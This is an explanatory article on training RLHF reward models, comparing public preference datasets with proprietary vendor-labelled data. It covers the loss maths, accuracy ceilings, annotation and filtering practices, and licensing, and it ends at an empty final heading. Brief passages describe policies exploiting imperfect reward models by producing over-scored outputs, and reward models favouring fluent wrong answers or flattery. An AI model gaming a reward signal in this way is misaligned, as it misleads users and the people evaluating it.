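# Training reward models on public preference datasets versus proprietary annotations

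## What a reward model learns from preference data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use these numbers to train the language model that writes the answers, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers. Somebody has marked one answer as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected").

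Public preference datasets are collections of preference pairs that anyone can download. Proprietary, or in-house, datasets contain pairs that a company pays its own or a vendor's annotators to label and does not release. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and adds that much of the industry regards human data as a barrier to competitors. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this spending produces a better reward model, because no laboratory appears to have released its full in-house data for a clean comparison. The evidence is partial, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of what the training does.

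### The three steps

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out the procedure for a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the language model being trained (called the policy), an earlier version of it and the post's author, and hired labellers to pick the better of two. They then trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices. Finally, they used the reward model to score the policy's summaries and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The cycle can then repeat with summaries from the improved policy. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate examples.

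The policy does not chase the score alone. From each score the researchers subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's output becomes less probable under the model it started from:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed partly because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of summary. Its scores are unreliable for summaries very different from those, and a policy trained to maximize the score will learn to produce ones that the reward model scores too highly.

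In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds and called the result InstructGPT. They count the preliminary training on human-written answers as step one, so their numbering differs, but the later stages are the same. A reward model can also be used without the compute needed to train the policy further. This method, known as best-of-N, samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

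### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Engineers take off the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The trouble is that no annotator ever supplied a number. To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

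P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Take scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 gives a predicted preference of 0.69 for A. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator chose:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the annotator chose B. The correction to the scores is more than twice as strong when the annotator chose B, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.69 rather than 0.31 in magnitude. This is the standard loss, though there are variants, such as the version with a margin that Meta used for its Llama 2 models.

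The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. OpenAI's researchers dealt with this by shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The label "chosen" is also relative. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, and the label records only which one the annotator found less bad.

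*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves what the gap between two answers' scores should converge to. Minimising the loss brings the predicted preference rates as close as possible to the actual rates in the data. If 69 of 100 annotators would pick A over B, the best gap is 0.8. This holds as long as some set of scores can reproduce the rates. Sometimes none can, because people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can represent all three preferences. Training then settles on the closest rates that scores can express, where closeness is averaged over all pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Two datasets that the same people labelled under the same instructions can therefore produce different reward models just because they compare different pairs of answers.

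In practice, the gap between two responses' scores is a less reliable guide to how divided annotators are than the theorem suggests. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so a reward model can learn that a vote was close only from the labels on similar pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that standard reward models are about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

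### Accuracy and its ceiling

Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, based the first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, on this measure. Random scores get 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.8.

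Even a perfect reward model cannot reach 100% accuracy where people disagree, because the test label is one person's choice and another person would sometimes have chosen differently. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the general rule in a study of emotion labels, and it applies directly to preference labels. When the test label comes from a randomly drawn annotator, the best possible predictor always picks the most likely label for each item, so the accuracy ceiling is the average probability of that label across items.

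Let p be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular of the two answers in a preference pair. The best possible accuracy on that pair is p. Two annotators drawn independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they agree when both choose the popular answer or both choose the other. If annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the rate Stiennon and colleagues found among their own researchers, the highest possible accuracy across all pairs depends on how the disagreement is spread over them.

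Suppose first that annotators always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, where they agree half the time. If f is the share of pairs on which they always agree, an overall agreement rate of 73% means f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.73, so f = 0.46. The best predictor gets all of that 46% right and half of the remaining 54%, for an accuracy of 73%.

Suppose instead that every pair is equally noisy, so that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 for each pair. Solving for p gives 0.84. The best predictor always picks the popular answer and is right 84% of the time.

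When two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, the best possible accuracy at predicting one annotator's choices is between 73% and 84%, whatever the mixture of clear and contested pairs. If p is the probability that an annotator picks the more popular response in a pair, then d = 2p − 1 ranges from 0 (coin flip) to 1 (unanimity). Expected agreement on that pair is (1 + d²)/2, and the best accuracy is (1 + d)/2. Agreement of 73% means that d² averages 0.46. Because d² is never larger than d, the average of d is at least 0.46, so the best accuracy is at least 73%. The average of d also cannot exceed the square root of the average of d², which is 0.68, so the best accuracy is at most 84%.

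Real preference data fall somewhere between equal noise on every pair and a clean division into clear cases and coin flips. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows that noise varies within one dataset, where annotators split 11 to 11 over one pair of summaries and were unanimous about another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models annotation errors as gradually more frequent as two answers come closer in quality. A reward model with 73% accuracy on such data may have nothing left to learn, or it may be as much as 11 points below the highest accuracy possible, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

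The rate at which annotators agree is a lower bound on the best accuracy a reward model can reach, though people often quote it as the upper limit. One annotator's label can serve as a prediction of another's, and the best possible predictor does at least as well. This casts doubt on a common estimate, repeated by Lambert and colleagues, that disagreement caps accuracy at 60 to 70% on older test sets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. OpenAI's labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time on a subset of those comparisons, so either that subset was unusually easy or the estimated cap is too low.

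The ceiling also depends on how the test labels are produced. If each label is the majority vote of three annotators instead of one annotator's choice, the ceiling rises from 84% to 93% in the equal-noise case but stays at 73% in the coin-flip case. A language model may label pairs far more consistently than people do. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-labelled data have low noise and high bias. A reward model can therefore score higher on an AI-labelled test than on a human-labelled one without being any better at predicting human preferences, so accuracies from different test sets can barely be compared.

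Random noise in the training labels is a different and milder problem, because random errors partly cancel. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which randomly swapping chosen and rejected answers left accuracy almost unchanged, up to a point. Cheap, noisy labels can be more useful for training than their agreement rate suggests, provided the mistakes are random.

### What "public versus proprietary" bundles together

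Suppose a company reports that a reward model trained on its own data beats one trained on a public dataset. The datasets may differ in at least six ways: who labelled the pairs, the labelling guidelines, the prompts, the models that generated the answers, the number of pairs, and how recent they are. Any of these differences could produce the result, regardless of who owns the data.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened in part for their ability to spot harmful output. A public dataset may rest on an unscreened crowd or on no people at all. In both cases, training pools many individual preferences into a single score, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick emphasise in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). The guidelines matter as much as the people. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training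 data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models, so the same person could correctly mark the same pair of responses in opposite ways at the two stages. Outsiders can rarely check the guidelines because laboratories normally don't release them, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. The rating scale also affects the data, since an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces a choice, while a five-point scale allows a tie.

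The prompts for InstructGPT came mainly from OpenAI's customers. About 46% of them asked for a piece of writing and only about 4% for a summary, so they poorly match the Reddit summarization data OpenAI had collected two years earlier. The important property of the answers is whether they are on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy in training or a close relative of it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an early test of this with two policies. One was trained on comparisons that the researchers kept collecting as it improved, the other only on comparisons of the original model's output. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the first policy 71% of the time. On a simpler task, continuing a text in a given style, the two did about equally well. Even without better annotators, in-house collection has an advantage, because a company can have its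 newest model's answers compared every week, whereas a downloaded dataset contains answers from other organizations' models.

The number of pairs in a preference dataset can overstate how many independent judgements it contains. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 correlated pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. A dataset's age worsens the problem of where its answers came from, because a reward model trained on the output of weak older models must score answers better than any it has seen.

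In an early comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time to those of the same base model trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. But FLAN contains no preference labels, its tasks lean towards classification and short questions, and the training method was different. The test also used prompts from OpenAI's customers and judgements from OpenAI's labellers. The result shows that OpenAI's in-house data and training method together suited its purposes better, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of proprietary labels alone.

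Public and private preference datasets can both have human or AI labels, so a finding that human labels work better than AI labels does not show that private data work better than public data. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has AI labels, while the public HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA have human labels. The 64,832 summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues began as OpenAI's in-house annotation, and the company later published them with the same labels. A company can also have a language model choose the preferred responses and keep the results private. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, uses a language model to generate labels in its Constitutional AI method.

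Different kinds of study measure different things about a reward model. Only company reports have access to in-house data, and they can show whether a company's data, base model and training method together predict its own annotators' preferences better than public data do. Benchmarks rank finished reward models on fixed pairs, which helps a user choose one but doesn't separate the effects of those three ingredients. Measuring the effect of one ingredient requires a controlled experiment that changes it and holds the rest fixed, and most of these experiments have to use public data. Annotator studies test whether a reward model that fits the people who labelled its training data also fits people who did not. The purpose of a reward model is to produce a better policy. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and only training a policy against the reward model and then judging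 what it writes can show whether a gain in accuracy improves the policy.

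## Public preference datasets and how they were made

Developers can train a reward model without paying for annotation by using one of several well-known public datasets. The labels in these datasets come from paid crowdworkers, volunteers, forum voters, chatbot users or GPT-4. The source of the labels affects what a reward model learns and who may legally use the dataset.

### Paid crowds and volunteers

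Like OpenAI's summary comparisons, HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") began as in-house annotation. Anthropic collected the comparisons to train its own assistant, then released them and said it hoped such releases would become standard practice. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a crowdworker typed a request, saw two answers from a language model and picked one, and the conversation continued from that answer. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the worse answer, so these conversations deteriorated. The researchers came to think that having workers pick the worse answer had made it harder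 to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but showed little good behaviour.

Nearly all the answers came from Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter models. About 86,000 comparisons (44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness) involve a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. Another 54,000, nearly all for helpfulness, involve answers that an early reward model selected by best-of-N, usually with N = 16. The last 22,000 involve policies that Anthropic retrained roughly every week for about five weeks, so they were close to on-policy, but only for Anthropic's models.

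Anthropic did little checking of its crowdworkers' judgments. Early on, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers judged them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by whether their choices were sound. Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. Anthropic bet that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, though they suspected that this sample was harder than the rest. Workers also often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them.

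OpenAI managed its labellers much more closely for the summary comparisons described earlier. Stiennon and colleagues first compared summaries themselves, argued over their disagreements and wrote instructions. New labellers got immediate feedback on some comparisons, including the researchers' own choice and the reason for it. OpenAI kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale and could take hard cases to a shared chat room or to office hours. Part of the gap between OpenAI's 77% agreement and Anthropic's 63% exists because OpenAI selected labellers for agreement, and summaries are probably easier to compare than open-ended conversations. Managing labellers this closely limited the dataset to one task. OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons also cover a single task, answering questions with the help of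 web searches.

Unpaid volunteers created the Open Assistant dataset. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish. Each conversation is a tree, in which one message can have several competing replies. Volunteers ranked the replies, and the organisers merged the rankings into one order with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure for conflicting rankings. The merged order does not show how much the volunteers disagreed.

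The project rewarded good contributions with points and leaderboards. It automatically removed messages that several users marked as spam, and moderators watched a "Trollboard" of the users with the most complaints against them. A small number of enthusiasts wrote a large part of the dataset. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The respondents came from the project's Discord channel, so they may not represent all contributors.

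Open Assistant's most unusual feature is that people wrote nearly all the answers. A reward model normally has to score text that a language model wrote. The policies that Open Assistant trained with its reward models did not improve as consistently as InstructGPT had, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the human-written answers are part of the reason. Anthropic had the reverse problem with reward models trained only on model-written answers. They scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American elections, which a researcher had written as a test, much higher than an honest "I don't know". Neither case is a controlled experiment, but both fit the earlier evidence that a reward model works best on the kind of text it was trained on.

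### Votes from forums and chat sites

Forum votes are an inexpensive source of preference data because people have already cast them. Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset (SHP, 2023) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. More people see earlier comments, which makes raw scores an unfair comparison, so SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score.

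Suppose one reply to a cooking question appears at nine o'clock and ends up with 20 points, while another appears at noon and ends up with 50. The noon reply scored higher with less time to collect points, so the dataset records it as preferred. If the nine o'clock reply had the 50 points instead, its head start could explain the lead, and the pair wouldn't show which reply readers preferred.

This rule deals with exposure but not with herding. Reddit displays the scores, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the totals differ from what independent voters would have produced. The higher-scoring comment is also not necessarily the more accurate one, and most comments cite no sources. The pairs overlap heavily because the researchers took up to 50 comments from a post, which could in principle make 1,225 pairs. The dataset therefore holds far fewer than 385,563 independent judgements.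 The researchers suggest limiting the number of pairs per post. They also found that accuracy on most test pairs from the cooking forum improved when they trained only on pairs where one comment had at least twice the other's score.

*StackExchange Paired* uses votes from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites to pair higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones, with at most ten pairs per question. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the Stack Exchange data contains over 10 million instructions. The dataset's documented processing includes no timestamp check, so by the Stanford researchers' argument, some of its labels only reflect which answer was posted first. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* combines Reddit and Stack Exchange data and has between 1 and 10 million examples. People wrote the answers in all these datasets, so they share Open Assistant's mismatch.

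Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes on models' answers. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site's operators have released some of these votes as datasets. Visitors choose their own prompts, and the answers come from models that were current at the time, but visitors apply their own standards and no vendor trains them. The datasets share a weakness with HH-RLHF, which is that the person judging the answers also wrote the prompt. Lambert, in his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, asks whether these should be two different people, because a prompt's author may reward an answer for flattery.

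### Labels from GPT-4

Two datasets from late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Their prompts came from existing collections, including ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. UltraFeedback contains ratings of individual answers, which have to be converted into preference pairs. According to Lambert, the usual method is to pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some pairs therefore contrast an excellent answer with a terrible one, while others contrast two good answers.

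*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, which publishes a rival dataset, makes two criticisms of these GPT-4-labelled datasets. The first is that the labels can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, and GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on the benchmark RewardBench. This argument is weak because the paper elsewhere dismisses RewardBench as no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly on the grounds that some of its pairs contain cues that give away the preferred answer. The second, more serious criticism is that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Collecting more labels from GPT-4 would not average out this bias.

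### How NVIDIA built its human-labelled datasets

NVIDIA kept human annotators for its HelpSteer series and spent more on each label. The second version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), took more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, and NVIDIA's own models wrote most of the answers. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, working through the vendor Scale AI, rated each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each answer, compared with one in the original HelpSteer, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly.

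The annotators also compared the two answers directly, and NVIDIA later released these comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the comparisons contain information the ratings lack. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

HelpSteer3-Preference follows the same design on a larger scale. Its general and scientific prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT that ends in April 2024. Its coding and non-English prompts come from ShareGPT, which ends a year earlier. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. The pool ranged in size from Google's Gemma 2B to NVIDIA's Nemotron 4, which has 340 billion parameters. In conversations with several turns, these models also rewrote ChatGPT's earlier responses so that none of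 its text remained.

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for tasks in other languages. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific tasks, work experience in software for coding tasks, and fluency for multilingual tasks. About 57% of the annotators for general tasks were in the United States. For coding tasks, about 25% were in the United States and another 35% were in India and Egypt combined.

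Between three and five annotators judged each pair independently. They could search the web but not use AI tools, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. The scale has six points and no middle:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | Answer 1 is much better |
| −2 | Answer 1 is better |
| −1 | Answer 1 is slightly better |
| 1 | Answer 2 is slightly better |
| 2 | Answer 2 is better |
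| 3 | Answer 2 is much better |

Annotators could also declare that neither answer was valid, and a single such vote removed the pair from HelpSteer3-Preference. NVIDIA then kept only the three labels closest to each other. If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the pair. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Wang and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2-Preference in which four annotators label a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, which is too far apart, so the pair is discarded. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 are close enough to pass this filter, but their average rounds to zero. NVIDIA treats such a pair as a tie and leaves it out when training reward models.

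HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs, including ties. Of these, 18,638 are general, 4,918 are scientific, 8,857 are about code and 8,063 are in languages other than English. NVIDIA kept three labels for each pair, for a total of more than 121,000 judgements. HH-RLHF has somewhat more, 162,000, but covers four times as many comparisons because Anthropic collected only one label for each.

The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose "better" (−2 or 2), while Translated's labels cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firmer judgements. They also note that the multilingual prompts were older and probably easier, so the two answers would differ less. Because each vendor worked on different prompts, we cannot separate these explanations using the data.

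### Why the published agreement is too high

HelpSteer3-Preference reports an agreement of 0.89 between annotators, on a statistic called quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. It compares the typical squared gap between two people's labels for the same pair with the gap that chance alone would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap within a pair) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random labelling. Differences between labels are squared, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts far more than one between 2 and 3. A kappa of 0.89 does not mean that annotators agreed on 89% of pairs. NVIDIA calculated this figure after removing the labels and pairs that would have lowered it most.

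Wang and colleagues reported annotator agreement at each stage of filtering HelpSteer2-Preference. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, which they call moderate. They then raised it through filtering alone, without revising any labels. It reached 0.843 after they kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs whose labels varied widely, and 0.878 after they also removed ties.

NVIDIA's rule of dropping every pair whose labels span more than two points can make even random labels appear to have "strong" agreement. Suppose three annotators label every pair by rolling a die with the faces −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so that true agreement is zero. Of the 216 possible rolls, 60 survive the filter: 54 in which all three labels favour the same answer, and six that mix −1 and 1. Among these, the average squared gap between two annotators' labels for the same pair is 1.47, while the average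 expected by chance is 8.6. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.47/8.6, or 0.83 (0.76 if −1 and 1 count as one step apart instead of two).

NVIDIA's annotators clearly agreed more than chance would predict. Random labels would fail the spread test on 72% of pairs with three labels, whereas about 10% of the real pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference failed it, and the raw kappa of 0.489 is well above zero. However, the filtered kappa is weak evidence of how much the annotators agreed.

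The rule also has the odd consequence that a pair with five valid labels can never fail the spread test. At least three of the five must favour the same answer, and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. If the labels are −3, −2, 2, 3 and 3, two annotators clearly prefer the first answer and three clearly prefer the second. NVIDIA's procedure keeps 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.67, and records that the second answer is "much better". HelpSteer2 assigned the extra annotators to answers on which the first three had disagreed, so some of the most contested pairs may look settled in the data.

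Raw agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference was probably also well below 0.89, given the similar procedure, although its annotators had to meet higher requirements. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high figure. They compare 0.89, which includes ties, with a figure of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference that leaves them out. The comparable HelpSteer2-Preference figure, with ties included, is 0.843.

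While NVIDIA was collecting HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of this improvement is real, because NVIDIA clarified how its guidelines applied to awkward cases, which can change what annotators choose. But during the same period it also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and by the end it and its vendor had excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement over helpfulness can reflect honest differences in taste, and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

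Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagreed may well be worth it for training, since it removes careless labels along with contested ones, but it makes test accuracy harder to interpret. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach is higher on the remaining pairs than on the full range of things people ask, so a high score partly reflects the absence of hard cases. HH-RLHF was filtered much less. Anthropic left out comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference, but it had only one label per pair and so couldn't filter on disagreement.

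### How datasets age

Preference data go out of date mainly because language models improve. NVIDIA's researchers now regard the answers in HH-RLHF as weak and its prompts as simple, because people asked less of the chatbots of 2022. Between the first two HelpSteer datasets, average answer length tripled from 497 to 1,493 characters, and the average coherence score rose to 3.64 out of 4. With nearly every answer coherent, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The prompts also changed from business documents to chat, so better models may not account for the whole shift. Still, a reward model trained on old answers learns to detect incoherence, which new answers rarely have, and learns less about telling a correct answer from one that only sounds correct.

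Language coverage is another limit. Among the main general-purpose releases up to the end of 2024, only Open Assistant went beyond English. HelpSteer3-Preference added 13 more natural languages, but its categories don't overlap, so it has no coding questions in Korean, for example.

HelpSteer3-Preference is ageing in the same way. Its answers come from models that were popular in August 2024, its guidelines require annotators to skip questions that need knowledge of later events, and its multilingual prompts date from before April 2023. The dataset came out in March 2025, and by late 2026 its answers were more than two years old.

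### What limits their use

Companies are not always allowed to use the most effective datasets. UltraFeedback and Nectar contain labels generated by GPT-4, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Wang and colleagues regard this as a legal risk for any company that trains its own language model on such data. The Stanford researchers scraped Reddit under its terms of use, without a separate agreement with Reddit. Those terms say that users own their comments and that permission to copy and display them is revocable. Posts in a Stack Exchange data dump have a standard licence, but its version depends on the date of each post.

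| Dataset | Who chose the better answer | Who wrote the answers | Languages | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | English | MIT |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | 35 | Apache 2.0 |
| SHP | Reddit voters | Reddit users | English | Reddit's terms, no standard licence |
| StackExchange Paired | Site voters | Site users | English | CC BY-SA for the original posts |
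| UltraFeedback, Nectar | GPT-4 | Mostly language models | English | OpenAI's terms restrict competing models |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Vendor's annotators | Mostly NVIDIA's models | English | CC BY 4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two vendors' annotators | 17 models | English and 13 others | CC BY 4.0 |

The MIT, Apache and CC BY licences all permit commercial use, but a dataset's makers have to plan from the start to release it under one of them. NVIDIA used only models whose licences allow commercial use of their output, and it needed a contract with Mistral to release the answers from two of them. None of the 17 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A company that labels its own models' answers for its own use needs nobody's permission, so the need for a licence that permits commercial use makes public data even less on-policy by comparison.

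The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines also require annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and anything unsafe. These precautions are reasonable for a public release, but a reward model trained on this dataset alone gets almost no examples of good refusals or of careful answers about a patient's symptoms. Someone relying on public data would have to find those elsewhere, for instance in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where the answers are older and the labels noisier.

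Many datasets come without detailed annotation instructions. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers little guidance beyond asking them to prefer helpful and honest answers, and Reddit's voters followed their own standards. Open Assistant and NVIDIA did publish their guidelines. Contracts may partly explain why more companies do not release vendor-labelled data. Lambert reports that a vendor's default terms often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data it bought.

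Lambert goes further, stating that as of 2026 no open model has fully open human preference data released with the methods used to collect it. Open Assistant is an exception if the claim is taken literally. In 2023 the project released its data, guidelines, reward models and the policies it trained with them. Those policies are all obsolete, and some started from Meta's first LLaMA models, whose licence ruled out commercial use, but the human preferences used to train them are public.

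The claim is more accurate for more recent models. NVIDIA comes closest to meeting Lambert's standard, since it published HelpSteer2-Preference with its guidelines, a reward model trained on it and a chatbot trained with that reward model. But both models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on its own preference data. According to Wang and colleagues, Meta disclosed that it had used 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modelling in Llama 3, but gave no further details. NVIDIA's chatbot therefore depends on a much larger undisclosed dataset as well as the documented public one. To meet the standard, a developer would have to start from a model with no earlier preference training, or from one whose preference data were also public.

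These public datasets were still in use in late 2026. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used them for a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its verdict. The team gathered about 109,000 pairs from four existing sources, including HelpSteer3 and an 80,000-pair mixture of older data from the company Skywork. A language model then judged every pair, and the team kept only those where its verdict matched the existing label, even when people had supplied that label.

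## In-house annotation and Meta's test of it against public data

A company that finds the public datasets too old, too noisy or too restricted can pay for its own preference labels. It then controls the prompts, answers and guidelines, but buying the labels is difficult. Lambert, who describes such purchases in unusual detail, considers collecting human data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

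### Buying preference data

The buyer first needs a vendor. Good annotators are scarce, so vendors can choose their customers. They favour large budgets and well-known names, and a newcomer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Lambert also reports that vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

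The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions, which cover corner cases and set priorities for when two good qualities conflict. OpenAI's guidelines for the InstructGPT labellers are the best-known public example. Vendors plan their annotators' time weeks or months ahead, and a buyer must book work on mathematics or code weeks in advance. The buyer may not be able to postpone if its model isn't ready on the agreed date.

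A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, typically runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration: the buyer inspects the labels, finds where annotators interpreted the instructions differently than it intended, and asks for changes. It usually discards more of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

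The schedule works only if the buyer can train on each batch as it arrives and measure the result. Otherwise the buyer's corrections reach the vendor too late. A team doing this for the first time may reach the last weeks with no improvement, and then has to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used to train a final model.

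Teams that buy their own annotations can correct the guidelines halfway through, while someone who downloads a public dataset has to accept how its annotators understood the task. Vendor contracts often forbid releasing the improved data unless the buyer negotiated other terms before signing. Many new teams avoid collecting annotations and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model.

### Why companies want answers from their own model

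Companies keep buying labels partly because they want on-policy data, meaning comparisons of answers from the model they are currently training. Suppose an early policy often contradicts itself, and annotators mark those answers down, so the reward model learns to penalise contradictions. After a round of training, the policy rarely contradicts itself but has started to pad its answers with needless caveats. The reward model was trained on few labelled examples of padding, so its scores for padded answers are little better than guesses. If those scores are too high, the next round of training will produce more padding. Collecting new comparisons of the latest answers would give the reward model data on how people rate them.

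*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives this as Meta's reason for collecting new comparisons before each round of training. The paper warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it is never trained on the latest policy's answers. Lambert adds that each family of models has its own habits of phrasing. Example answers written by people don't have to be on-policy, since the language model learns to imitate them, and a company can reuse them for later models.

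Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented". He cites as support the repeated rounds of training behind Llama 2 and the early Claude models, and later work on mismatches between reward models and policies. The repeated rounds are weak evidence because each one also brought more data and a better starting model. OpenAI's 2019 experiment was better controlled. Fresh comparisons helped with summaries but not with continuing a text in a given style, which suggests that the benefit depends on how far the policy moves from the answers people have already labelled.

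### What laboratories disclosed in 2025 and 2026

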